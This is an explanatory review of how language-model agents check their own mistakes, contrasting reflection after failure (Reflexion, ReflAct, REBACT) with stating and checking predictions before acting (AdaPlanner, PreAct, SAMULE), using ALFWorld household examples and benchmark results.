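# Self-reflection after failure and prediction checking before action in language-model agents: when each catches mistakes

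## Two ways for an agent to check itself, shown on one household task

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions step by step. The model reads a description of its situation, writes a command, reads the result, and writes the next command. These agents search the web, run code and operate other software. An early mistake tends to spoil later steps, because the model chooses each command based on all the earlier commands and results.

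An agent can look for its own mistakes in two ways. In retrospective reflection, the agent reviews actions it has already taken and writes down what went wrong. In a prediction check, the agent states the result it expects before it acts, compares that with the actual result, and reconsiders if the two differ. Both can work through prompting alone. They catch different mistakes, and a small household task shows most of the difference.

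### The agent loop and ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop in the following notation. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything it has seen and done so far. A trial is one complete attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit, and a trajectory is the full record of a trial.

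ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") adds thoughts to this loop. A thought is formally an action, but it only adds text to the context, without changing anything outside the agent or returning an observation. The model can use a thought to split a goal into parts, track progress, respond to something unexpected or note a mistake, but ReAct has no separate checking step. Researchers use it as the standard baseline for methods that add one.

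Thoughts help on average. On household tasks, with one trial per task, Yao and colleagues got a 71% success rate from their best ReAct prompt and 45% from their best prompt without thoughts. But a thought that misdescribes the situation can also do harm, because the model relies heavily on its thoughts when choosing the next action. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of that choice, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible commands. With a small Llama model, adding thoughts cut the average entropy from 1.23 to 0.30.

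The source of ReAct's gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the test tasks, not to the interleaved thoughts. If that is right, when another method beats ReAct on these tasks, part of its lead may come from its examples.

### The test environments

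Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The agent reads a list of the furniture in a room and types commands such as "go to", "take", "open" or "cool". The six types of task include cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then putting it somewhere. The usual test consists of 134 games in rooms that do not appear in the training set. The game signals when the agent has completed the task, but never signals that an attempt has gone wrong.

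Three other benchmarks matter here:

- *ScienceWorld*, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity, which the agent carries out as experiments in a text world.
- *WebShop*, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products and 12,087 written requests, where the agent must find and buy a matching item.
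- *GAIA*, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions that call for web browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning. People answered 92% of them and GPT-4 with plugins 15%; by October 2025 the top run on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8% on the public validation questions.

### One failed command

Kim and colleagues show an ALFWorld trajectory in which the agent must cool some lettuce and put it on a countertop. The agent picks up lettuce 1 from countertop 2. Without moving, it issues the command "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1", and the game returns "Nothing happens." The command is sensible, but the agent has to be at the fridge to use it.

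ALFWorld gives that same two-word reply whether a command fails or changes nothing, so the cause could be a wrong object name, bad grammar or the wrong location. Shridhar and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes its most probable action will tend to repeat the failing command. They had their agent try alternative commands from a list until one succeeded.

Suppose the agent gets stuck like this and the trial fails. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent then writes a critique, which it reads in its next trial. It might write, "I tried to cool the lettuce while I was still at countertop 2. Next time I will carry it to fridge 1 before I use the cool command." This note gives the agent a good chance of getting the second trial right. But the work from the first trial is lost, and to write the note, the model had to find the one bad command in a record of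 up to 30 actions.

A critique can misidentify the cause of a failure and still help on the next trial if it records the right fact, as an example from the Reflexion experiments suggests. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and twice issued "use desklamp 1" there without effect. In its critique, the agent blamed the order of its search and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The trajectory suggests that the agent was simply in the wrong place, as with the lettuce. The critique also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, which is probably why the second trial succeeded. In that trial, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug first, the same order it had blamed, and then switched on the lamp.

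With a prediction check, the agent would write what it expects before issuing the command, such as "the lettuce will now be cold". The response "Nothing happens" would contradict that immediately, while the agent is still holding the lettuce and can fix the plan with one extra command, "go to fridge 1". The mismatch shows only that some assumption behind the command was false, so the agent still has to work out that it was standing in the wrong place.

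An attentive agent could notice this failure without a prediction, because "Nothing happens" is already an error message. The agent in the printed trajectory made no prediction. Kim and colleagues had prompted it to describe its state in relation to the goal before every action. After the failed command, it identified the problem in that description, and two commands later the lettuce was cold. The agent was still looking back, but within the trial and one step at a time.

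Predictions should matter more when the environment's reply looks ordinary. Shinn and colleagues report that a common error in failed ALFWorld trials is that the agent thinks it has an item it never picked up. If such an agent writes down that it expects to find the lettuce in its inventory, then checks and reads "You are not carrying anything", it has caught a false assumption without any error message.

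### True predictions about the wrong object, and a harmless surprise

In another version of the example, the task still asks for lettuce, but the agent has picked up a tomato. It correctly predicts that the fridge will cool the tomato and that the tomato will end up on the countertop. A prediction check only compares results with expectations, so it finds no mismatch at any of these steps, even though the agent has the wrong aim. To find the error, the agent has to reread the task and compare it with what it has done.

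Kim and colleagues examine a run with a mix-up like this. The task called for a clean soap bar, and the agent picked up a soap bottle. It put the bottle back, but its next thought was to search the same cabinet again, and it got stuck in a loop. When the researchers replaced that thought with a statement of the agent's state and goal, the agent moved on to another place and finished the task.

The prediction check can catch this mistake only if the agent also predicts that putting the object down will complete the task. ALFWorld signals success, so if no signal comes, that prediction has failed. But the agent finds this out only after carrying out the whole wrong plan, and the check works only in an environment that signals success while the agent can still act. In WebShop, a purchase ends the attempt whether or not the item was the right one.

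The opposite problem appears while the agent is still searching. It opens a cabinet, having predicted that the lettuce will be inside, and finds the cabinet empty. The result differs from the prediction, and the difference matters, because the agent must now look elsewhere. Yet opening the cabinet was not a mistake. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, according to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the only uncertainty is about where the relevant objects are, and an agent can handle it by keeping a probability for each place and rescaling after each look. If $p_k$ is the probability of the place that turned out to be empty, every other probability $p_i$ becomes

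$$\frac{p_i}{1 - p_k}.$$

Suppose the agent estimates a 50% chance that the object is in the fridge, 30% that it is on the countertop and 20% that it is in the cabinet, and checks the cabinet first because it is nearest. If the cabinet is empty, the probability rises to 62.5% for the fridge and 37.5% for the countertop. The agent's own estimates gave an 80% chance that the cabinet would be empty, so if it treats that result as an error, it may abandon a good search plan.

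One remedy is to predict several outcomes instead of one. *PreAct* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that asks for the possible outcomes and a response to each. In one household example, the agent had listed "No lettuce in fridge" as a possibility, and it looked elsewhere when that came true. At the same point, the ReAct agent began handling other things in the fridge. Reflecting after a failure can also help in a search. Shinn and colleagues credit part of Reflexion's gain to agents remembering across trials which places they have already searched.

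### Four practices that papers run together

In this literature, "reflection" and "prediction" refer to at least four different practices, and a paper's title doesn't reliably show which one it studies.

**Retrospective reflection** reviews actions the agent has already taken, either at the end of a trial, as in Reflexion, or in the middle of one. In *Agent-Reflex*, for instance, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "reflection" to mean recovery during a run, after a software tool returns an error or the user corrects the agent. They also object to critiques that an agent writes without further training, because the critique comes from the same model that failed and so rarely contradicts a tool result that is well formed but wrong. A prediction written in advance at least gives the agent something to compare with such a result, though the same model writes the prediction too.

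A **prediction check** requires the agent to state an expectation and compare it with the real result. Without the comparison, it is **lookahead**, in which the agent uses predicted results to choose an action before executing anything. At countertop 2, a lookahead agent would predict the results of "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1" and "go to fridge 1", then pick the more promising command. If it wrongly predicts that the first command works from across the room, it will choose that command, and lookahead alone gives it no way to discover the mistake. Kim and colleagues describe RAFA, a 2023 lookahead method that builds a small tree of predicted futures at every step. With two options per step and a depth of two steps, it calls the model 13 times for each real action: 3 calls to propose actions, 6 to predict observations and 4 to estimate how good the outcomes are.

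In **plan critique**, which also happens before execution, the agent looks for likely faults in a plan rather than predicting a particular observation. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "prospective reflection". Its agent compares each plan with three types of error drawn from past runs: failing to verify every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and checking content too superficially. A critic reading the plan "take the lettuce, cool it, put it on the countertop" might notice that it omits the trip to the fridge.

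The practices differ in whether they need an outside signal, meaning evidence of success or failure that the agent did not produce itself, such as a test result, error message or task score.

| Practice | When it acts | Evidence it uses | Needs an outside signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective reflection | After one or more actions, often after a failed trial | The trajectory and the task description | Often. Something must prompt the review: a score, an error message, a fixed rule or the agent's own judgement |
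| Prediction check | Before each action and again right after it | The stated expectation and the real observation | No, but it does need the real result of the action |
| Lookahead | Before an action | Imagined results only | No |
| Plan critique | Before the agent executes a plan | The plan, the task and a list of known faults | No |

Many systems combine several of these, which makes their scores hard to interpret. In PreAct, the agent checks its predictions against the real reply and briefly reviews what happened if none fit. PreFlect combines a plan critique with re-planning during the run. On GAIA, with GPT-4.1 and one attempt per question, Wang and colleagues report 46.06% for the basic agent, 58.18% for the full system, and 51.52% for the system without re-planning. Removing re-planning therefore eliminates more than half of the gain. The paper presents PreFlect as a move away from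 retrospective correction, but re-planning reacts to results the agent has already seen.

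## The case for looking back after a failure

When an agent runs out of steps on a household task, it leaves a record of every place it searched and every command that had no effect. Reflexion uses that record to change the text in the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

### How Reflexion works

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. One language model can fill all three roles with different prompts, and the evaluator can also be a simple rule.

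1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory $\tau_0$. In ALFWorld, the actor is a ReAct agent.
2. The evaluator $M_e$ gives the trajectory a score, $r_0 = M_e(\tau_0)$, which is often just success or failure.
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier critiques. It then writes a new critique, $sr_0$.
4. The agent adds the critique to its memory, which holds only the latest one to three critiques so that the prompt stays short.
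5. The environment resets, and the actor starts again from the beginning with the stored critiques in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts a trajectory or the trials run out. In ALFWorld, each new trial begins without the old trajectory, so the agent loses any fact that the critique left out.

### What the evaluator had to go on, and the original results

The evaluator has different information in each task, which affects how far a result carries over to real use. Because ALFWorld never signals failure, Shinn and colleagues needed a way to decide when to abandon a trial. In one version, a language model classifies the trajectory. The other version uses a fixed rule that contains no information about the solution. It counts a trial as failed if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions.

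The evaluator has much more information on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, because it can compare the agent's answer with the reference answer. It reports only whether the two match exactly. The agent never sees the reference answer, but it gets a reliable verdict that it would not have outside a benchmark. For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests and runs its code against them.

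| Task and model | Evidence the evaluator used | Attempts allowed | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, GPT-3 | The game's success signal and the fixed rule | 12 trials | About 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with Wikipedia search | Exact match with the reference answer | Until three failures in a row | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, short Python functions, GPT-4 | Tests the model wrote itself | One final answer, after private revisions | 80% | 91% |
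| WebShop, 100 shopping requests | Not specified | Four trials | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These results are from 2023, and the models are long out of date. The ALFWorld comparison was fairer than it may look, because the ReAct baseline also got a fresh trial whenever the rule flagged a failure. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the agent with critiques kept solving new tasks and finished with 130 of 134 solved.

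Shinn and colleagues stopped their WebShop experiment after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its critiques were not helpful. They attributed this to the search engine, since the agent has to invent its own queries and an ambiguous query can fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. In ALFWorld, the agent can see what it may do next in the text it has just read. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require a lot of varied exploration.

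Reflexion also lowered the score on MBPP, another set of Python problems, from 80.1% to 77.1%. Wrong programs passed the model's own tests far more often on MBPP than on HumanEval, so the agent submitted them without reflecting.

### Why a whole attempt can show what one step does not

The argument for waiting until the end rests on the difficulty of working out which earlier action caused a later result, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent spends 30 actions opening cabinets and never reaches the desk where the object is. Every command works and returns a normal reply. The mistake is the order of the search, which someone can see only by looking at all 30 actions together and knowing that the object never turned up.

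A score alone gives the agent little help in finding the action that caused the failure, since a zero applies equally to every action in the trial. In a critique, the model can name one action $a_i$, explain that it led to the bad actions $a_{i+1}$ and $a_{i+2}$, and propose a different action $a_i'$ in its place. Shinn and colleagues add that the lesson takes effect in the next trial without retraining and that people can read it.

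The paper's ALFWorld curve fits this account. Success jumps between the first and second trials, which the paper attributes to early mistakes that are easy to spot afterwards. It then climbs slowly over the remaining trials as the agent works through the places it has not yet searched. The baseline still failed in 22% of tasks through what the paper classes as hallucination, such as acting on an object it was not holding.

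The argument assumes that the model can find the cause of its failure, and weak models may not be able to. Reflexion did not improve the HumanEval score of starchat-beta, a small open model, which stayed at 26%. A failed trajectory is also usually compatible with several explanations, and an agent that writes down the wrong one will carry it into every later trial.

### How much of the gain comes from the critique?

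A second attempt helps even without a critique, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Being told that the first answer was wrong may help too. An experiment has to subtract both effects to measure how much the critique itself helps, and doing so can make a large difference. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) reports that ordinary step-by-step reasoning often beats Reflexion when every method may retry until it gets the answer right.

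The most detailed breakdown comes from question answering. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams and had them retry the ones they got wrong. In the plain-retry condition, the model was told only that its answer was incorrect. In the other conditions, it was also given some form of reflection it had written about its mistake. GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong on the first attempt.

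| What GPT-4 read before retrying | Final accuracy | Share of the 214 errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that its answer was wrong | 82.7% | 19% |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% | 21% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| Step-by-step instructions | 84.9% | 29% |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| A worked solution | 92.5% | 65% |
| All of these together | 93.2% | 68% |

First-attempt accuracy was 78.6%, so the notice alone produced 4.1 of the 14.6 points gained in the best condition. Renze and Guven set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so chance probably explains little of those 4.1 points. They suggest that the model either took more care or moved to its second choice, which is a good strategy on a multiple-choice question.

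The remaining gain of about 10 points may not all come from reflection, because the models saw the correct answer before writing their reflections. The researchers then deleted the answer's letter and text, but this does not remove the reasoning that leads to it. In the paper's sample question, the task is to multiply the number of letters in "Ames" by the number in "Iowa". With "16" deleted, the worked solution still shows that each word has four letters and that the two numbers should be multiplied. A Reflexion agent never has this help, because nobody shows it the right answer before it writes its reflection.

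The keywords and the general advice reveal the least about the answer, and with GPT-4 they added only 0.5 and 1.3 points, respectively, to the plain retry. Results varied for other models. Advice raised Llama 2 70B's score from 48.1% to 59.1%, but Cohere's Command R+ did slightly worse with advice than with the notice alone. No condition could score below the first attempt, because the models retried only the questions they had missed. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that a good explanation of an error helps a model fix it, but it doesn't measure how often an agent can produce such an explanation unaided.

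#### A lesson compared with the raw record

Agents that act over many steps can also pass the transcript of a failed attempt to the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, giving the agent the right passages in advance. Including the last transcript helped, and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by another 8 percentage points. They also tested the agent on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. It solved 60% with tests but no reflections, the same as the unaided model, and 68% with both.

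A larger and more recent experiment found no such advantage. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real bugs in Python projects, then retried each one under several conditions. The agent fixed 54 when retrying with no mention of the earlier attempt, 71 when given a shortened transcript of it, and 67 when given a lesson the model had written from that transcript. Adding a list of the failing tests and error lines to the lesson raised the number to 72. None of the gains over the plain retry was statistically significant, and the interval for the difference between the lesson and the transcript runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the lesson to 5 points better.

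The disagreement with the 2023 result may come from differences between the models. Earlier models had short context windows and handled long records badly, so a written critique helped by compressing the record. A current model can perhaps read the transcript and draw the lesson while it plans the retry, which would make the written critique less useful. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differ in task and size.

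Ye and colleagues also tested the bare notice of failure and found no significant effect. With the larger GPT-5.4, agents that got the notice fixed fewer bugs than agents that got nothing, by 7.1 points. This probably differs from Renze and Guven's result because ruling out one unnamed patch narrows the options far less than ruling out one answer from a short list. With GPT-5.4 mini, agents that got the transcript did 12.2 points better than agents that got the notice, though that run covered only 156 of the failures. The difference was not significant with GPT-5.4. So in this setting, the details of what happened seem to be the useful part of looking back.

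#### Several trials in a row

One retry is a limited test of Reflexion, which is supposed to accumulate lessons. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) allowed six trials. The agents with and without critiques shared the same first trial, then had equal numbers of further attempts. On WebShop, critiques raised the share of solved tasks from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano and from 45% to 51% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX. On MiniWoB, a collection of short tasks on simple web pages, critiques raised the share by 3.4 points with GPT and 1.6 points with DeepSeek, and lowered it by 1.3 points with GLM.

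The 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano is the clearest evidence for critiques in that comparison, and it comes from the benchmark where Reflexion had originally produced no improvement. Shinn and colleagues probably blamed the task too quickly. But the losses with GLM are a warning, even if they are small enough to be noise. In one WebShop case, the agent with critiques stuck to its account of the failure and had still not succeeded after six trials, whereas the agent without them tried a different product on its second trial and succeeded.

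Bai and colleagues then reran the tasks from the original paper with GPT-4o mini. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks over six trials with critiques and 74.6% over six trials without them, though each version solved more than a dozen tasks that the other missed. The best result, 81.3%, came from randomly hiding the critiques before about a quarter of the retries. This may let the agent explore more while still using what it learned from earlier failures.

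The HotpotQA rerun casts more doubt on the early numbers. In the 2023 experiments, the agents without critiques never corrected a question they had first answered wrongly, however often they retried. In the rerun, the agent without critiques went from 36% to 50% over five trials, and the agent with critiques finished at 49%. If retrying alone can correct that many answers, the gains in the original paper depended heavily on a baseline that for some reason never corrected any.

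Reflection helps most when the feedback identifies the fault. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms that split a large problem into smaller ones, and a judge explains why it rejected a solution. After 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection succeeded in 94 cases, compared with 67 when the agent generated a new solution without reflection. When the judge had rejected the method itself, the next attempt passed that part of the review in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without. For most of GPT-6 Luna's failures, however, the only feedback was that the result missed the target, and within three attempts it solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without. The agents with reflection also saw their previous code, which may account for some of their advantage.

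A critique can also raise the success rate without fixing the underlying fault. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that reflection improved the pass rate of every model tested on an open-ended task, but the models repeated their original category of failure in 85% of 567 attempts made after reflecting.

### Looking back before the attempt ends

Reflexion helps only from the next trial onwards, and only if the environment can reset. In two later methods, the agent looks back at its actions during the trial, so it can immediately use what it notices.

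#### ReflAct: restating the situation at every step

Kim and colleagues created ReflAct, the method behind the lettuce example, by changing one instruction in the ReAct prompt. The agent must "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before acting, instead of thinking about its condition and planning future actions. In one task, where the goal is to put a spray bottle on the toilet, a ReAct agent writes that it has found the bottle and needs to take it next, while a ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it closer to the goal.

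This small change is meant to address the fact that an agent's thought about its next action can rest on an unstated false belief. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to boil lead, saw a cup of it on a table, and left for the furnace as though it had picked the cup up. When the researchers replaced the agent's thought with a statement of its situation, it picked up the cup next.

On ALFWorld, with GPT-4o and one trial per task, ReflAct solved 93.3% of the tasks, ReAct solved 85.1%, and an agent that wrote no thoughts solved 76.1%. Across models, the gain was largest with Llama 3.1 8B, where success rose from 29.1% to 60.5%, and smallest with the 70B version, where it rose from 81.3% to 83.6%. With GPT-4o, success rose from 55.9% to 57.8% on ScienceWorld and from 20% to 35% on Jericho, a set of 20 text adventure games, which is an increase of three games.

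Kim and colleagues also added Reflexion to the ReAct agent, which after three trials still scored lower than ReflAct did on its first attempt. Adding Reflexion to ReflAct raised its score on ALFWorld from 93.3% to 94.8%, or two more tasks out of 134. Three trials is few compared with the twelve Reflexion originally had, but the comparison supports the view that the agent could have noticed many of the mistakes at the time, without needing Reflexion to repair them afterwards.

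The ReflAct instruction seems to help because it makes the agent compare its situation with its goal, rather than just write them down. With Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried prompts that made the agent state its situation, its goal, or both, without relating them. All three did worse than ReAct. A prompt that asked for both statements and a thought about the next action beat ReAct on ALFWorld but not on ScienceWorld or Jericho. Rewording the ReflAct instruction made little difference. With GPT-4o mini, three paraphrases scored between 64.1% and 65.7%, against 66.4% for the original.

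Some of ReflAct's gain may come from the more detailed worked example in its prompt. In the printed ALFWorld examples, the ReAct agent writes thoughts before only some of its actions, while the ReflAct agent writes a full account of its position before every action. This difference could matter because there is evidence that ReAct's performance depends on how closely the examples match the test. Kim and colleagues reworded two passages of the ReflAct example, which changed the scores by no more than 2.3 points, but they did not give ReAct an equally detailed example.

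Although the agent rereads its goal at every step, ReflAct doesn't always catch the error that a prediction check misses, where every action works as expected but the object is the wrong one. GPT-4o did worst on the heating tasks, at 78.3%, partly because the agent, when told to put a hot cup in a cabinet, sometimes found a mug first and tried to use that. Llama 3.1 8B had trouble with cleaning tasks for a similar reason. Its statements of the situation repeated the false assumption that it needed soap, although the clean command works at the sink without any.

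#### REBACT: revising the last action along with the next

Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect before Act*, make the review more explicit. In their method, REBACT, the model reads the latest result and decides, in a single call, whether an earlier action was wrong and what to do next. If it judges an action wrong, it must supply a different one, which the agent executes. Otherwise the agent takes the planned next action. In the lettuce example, the model would read "Nothing happens", mark the cool command as wrong, and replace it with "go to fridge 1".

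All the experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The baselines were ReAct and ADaPT, which breaks a task into smaller ones when the agent fails at it.

| Task | ReAct | ADaPT | REBACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | 91.79% | 83.58% | 98.51% |
| WebShop, 100 requests | 29% | 37% | 61% |
| TextCraft, 200 crafting tasks | 80% | 99% | 99.5% |

The WebShop result is the most striking, because the agent has to get the purchase right within one attempt. Corrections made up only a small share of model calls, from 8.7% in ALFWorld to 22.8% in TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft recipes. In TextCraft, the agent often tried to fetch an item that it had to craft, and it found out immediately because the command failed.

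It is hard to say how much of this comes from the review. Zeng and colleagues did not test REBACT without the review or compare REBACT with Reflexion. The prompts also differ in other ways. REBACT's ALFWorld prompt includes hints that the agent can hold only one item at a time and that the item's name must exactly match the name in the task. The second hint directly addresses the confusion between cups and mugs. The baselines used the prompts from their original papers, with added instructions only about the output format. The difference on ALFWorld is nine games, and a few good hints could account for several of them.

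#### Why these methods need no second trial

ReflAct and REBACT run a review at every step, so the trial doesn't have to be judged a failure first. In ALFWorld, this removes the need for Reflexion's rule about repeated actions, which lets an agent waste up to 30 actions before it reviews its work. Each review uses the environment's latest response as evidence, and a correction takes an extra action or two instead of restarting the task.

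But the agent has less information. At step 10 it does not know how the attempt will end, so a poor search order or a bad choice of product may still look reasonable. The mistake also has to be reversible. An agent can put down the wrong object, but it cannot take back a purchase in WebShop. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sent email, which an agent can only correct by writing another.

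## The case for predicting first and checking the prediction

An agent that reviews an action after seeing the result can usually interpret the result in a way that makes the action look sensible. Supporters of prediction checks therefore want the agent to state the result it expects before it acts. If it has written "the lettuce will now be cold", it can't decide afterwards that it was only testing whether the fridge worked.

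A mismatch also identifies one particular command while the reply is still the latest thing in the context, so the agent doesn't have to search the record of a whole failed trial. The agent can also check a prediction without knowing whether the whole task succeeded, which matters when a second attempt is impossible. Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *SAMULE* about agents that talk to users. Such an agent may get only one conversation, so it can't wait until the conversation ends to reflect.

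The prediction stays fixed, but the same language model usually judges whether it came true, and may accept a poor result as close enough. A failed prediction also shows only that the mistake happened at or before that step. If the agent never picked up the lettuce and first notices when a later command fails, it has already held a false belief for several steps.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) studied agents in Coin Collector, a simple text game in which the player moves between rooms. For one group of planning methods, it counted the rounds in which a move led to a different room from the one named in the plan. This happened in 809 of 3,953 rounds, but in only 4 of the 1,141 successful ones, so a mismatch almost always meant that the plan would fail. But in 805 of the 809 rounds, the game also rejected a later command from the same plan, typically about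 a step after the mismatch. When the environment rejects bad commands this quickly, checking predictions saves the agent very little.

### The procedure

In the notation used earlier for ReAct, $c_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$. A prediction check adds a world model $M$, which predicts what an action will do, and a comparison $D$. One language model often does both jobs with different prompts.

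1. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on $c_t$.
2. It predicts the next observation, $\hat{o}_{t+1} = M(c_t, a_t)$, and writes the prediction down.
3. It executes $a_t$ and reads the real observation $o_{t+1}$.
4. It computes $m_t = D(\hat{o}_{t+1}, o_{t+1})$, which is 1 if the two differ in a way that matters for the task and 0 otherwise.
5. If $m_t = 0$, it carries on with its plan. If $m_t = 1$, it looks for the false assumption behind the prediction and reconsiders the plan before choosing $a_{t+1}$.

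The prediction has to be about the action the agent actually takes. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the agent may choose a different action after reading a prediction. The world model then predicts the result of the new action, so that the prediction can be compared fairly with what happens.

### Why comparing the raw text fails

Requiring the prediction to match the game's reply exactly would flag a mismatch at almost every step. Suppose the agent predicts that it will find lettuce on countertop 2, and the reply lists a knife, some lettuce, a salt shaker and a soap bottle, as in an example from *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023). The prediction is right about the lettuce, which is all that matters, but the two texts barely overlap.

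Measuring how similar the predicted and observed texts are can miss a mistake. "You pick up the soap bar" and "You pick up the soap bottle" are nearly identical, yet an agent that has to clean the soap bar must notice the difference. Comparing screenshots is also unreliable, since the image changes whenever the clock in the corner does.

One remedy is to turn the expectation into a condition, such as "the agent is holding lettuce", and check only that. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines such a condition for each of the agent's tools and allows three answers: true, false and unknown. "Unknown" covers systems that take a while to show a change. Without it, an agent might place an order, fail to see it listed a second later, and order again.

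Another remedy is to ask a language model whether the difference is significant. This works for any kind of text, but the judge may again be too lenient. An overly strict judge also does harm. *As Expected?* (2026) points out that rejecting a good outcome causes unnecessary re-planning, while accepting a bad one delays needed re-planning.

The agent should skip the comparison for some actions. The method in *As Expected?* generates no expectation for actions that only seek information, such as opening a cabinet during a search. Its accuracy score was 94.78 with or without this exception.

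### AdaPlanner: assertions inside a plan

AdaPlanner is an early form of the prediction check. The model writes its plan as a Python program divided into subgoals, and ends each subgoal with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. For example, after fetching lettuce, the program asserts that the agent is holding lettuce. If an assertion fails, the model receives a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three exchanges with the game. The model then rewrites the plan and selects a subgoal to resume from, without resetting the game.

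The paper's worked example contains almost the same mistake as the cooling task described earlier. The agent has to put clean lettuce on the dining table, but the plan has it issue the clean command while it is away from the sink. The check fails, the model adds a trip to the sink, and the agent resumes from step 3, still holding the lettuce.

Because ordinary code does the comparison, the model can't explain away a failed assertion. But the model also writes the assertion, which may test too little. The check also runs only at the end of each subgoal, so an error can go unnoticed for a few commands.

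Sun and colleagues report that, with GPT-3-era models, AdaPlanner succeeded on 91.79% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and Reflexion on 88.06%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 80.60% and 52.99%. All of these models are now obsolete. The check also may not explain AdaPlanner's lead. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write its plans in plain language instead of code, AdaPlanner's success rate fell from 81% to 46%. Code makes assertions possible, but it also makes plans more precise, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

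Assertions also need a state that a program can read. A text game can supply one because it uses a regular format to report what the agent is holding. A customer's reply or a picture of a phone screen is much harder to test with a line of code, so later designs use a language model to check the prediction.

### PreAct: a list of possible outcomes

PreAct has the agent list several possible replies, plan a response to each, and re-plan if the real reply fits none of them. For database tasks, Fu and colleagues use a more specific rule that the agent must search its previous query for a mistake whenever the output differs from the prediction.

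In one database task, the PreAct and ReAct agents both began with the same wrong column name. The ReAct agent kept using it, while the PreAct agent looked up the real column names and corrected its query.

Listing several possible outcomes reduces the number of harmless surprises, but an agent that lists every possible outcome can never be surprised, so its check can't catch a mistake. This happens in PreAct's version of lateral thinking puzzles, a game in which the agent asks a host questions to uncover the truth behind a strange story. The prompt supplies the four possible replies, "Yes", "No", "Irrelevant" and "Redundant", and the agent adds a plan for each. Since no reply can fall outside the list, the agent is only planning for contingencies. Such planning may also explain part of PreAct's lead over ReAct on other tasks, such as the 10 points on household tasks with GPT-4.

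The check also depends on which predictions the agent can still read when the result arrives. By default, PreAct keeps all past predictions in the context, and in another mode it keeps only the latest one. Fu and colleagues also tried deleting every prediction from the history, so the agent wrote predictions but could never compare them with the results.

### SAMULE and Causal Reflection: deciding when a surprise is large enough

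In a conversation, no short list can cover everything the other person might say. Ge and colleagues have the agent predict the user's next reply and reflect only if the real reply deviates significantly. They call this foresight-based reflection. The agent starts with an empty reflection $r$ and repeats these steps until the task or the step limit ends:

1. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on the trajectory $\tau$ and the current reflection $r$.
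2. It predicts the user's response, $R_p$, from $\tau$ and $a_t$.
3. It acts and receives the true response, $R_t$.
4. A language model compares $R_p$ with $R_t$. If the difference is significant, the model writes a new reflection based on $\tau$, which replaces $r$.
5. The agent adds $a_t$ and $R_t$ to the trajectory.

As written, the algorithm generates the reflection before it adds the user's reply to the trajectory, so the model would have to explain an unexpected reply that it can't see. This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode, and implementations should add the reply first.

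Ge and colleagues tested SAMULE on Tau-bench, in which a simulated customer asks for help and the agent must follow company policy. SAMULE passed 75.97% of the retail tasks, Reflexion 69.75% and ReAct 64.87%. On the airline tasks, SAMULE passed 55.32%, Reflexion 48.50% and ReAct 46.40%.

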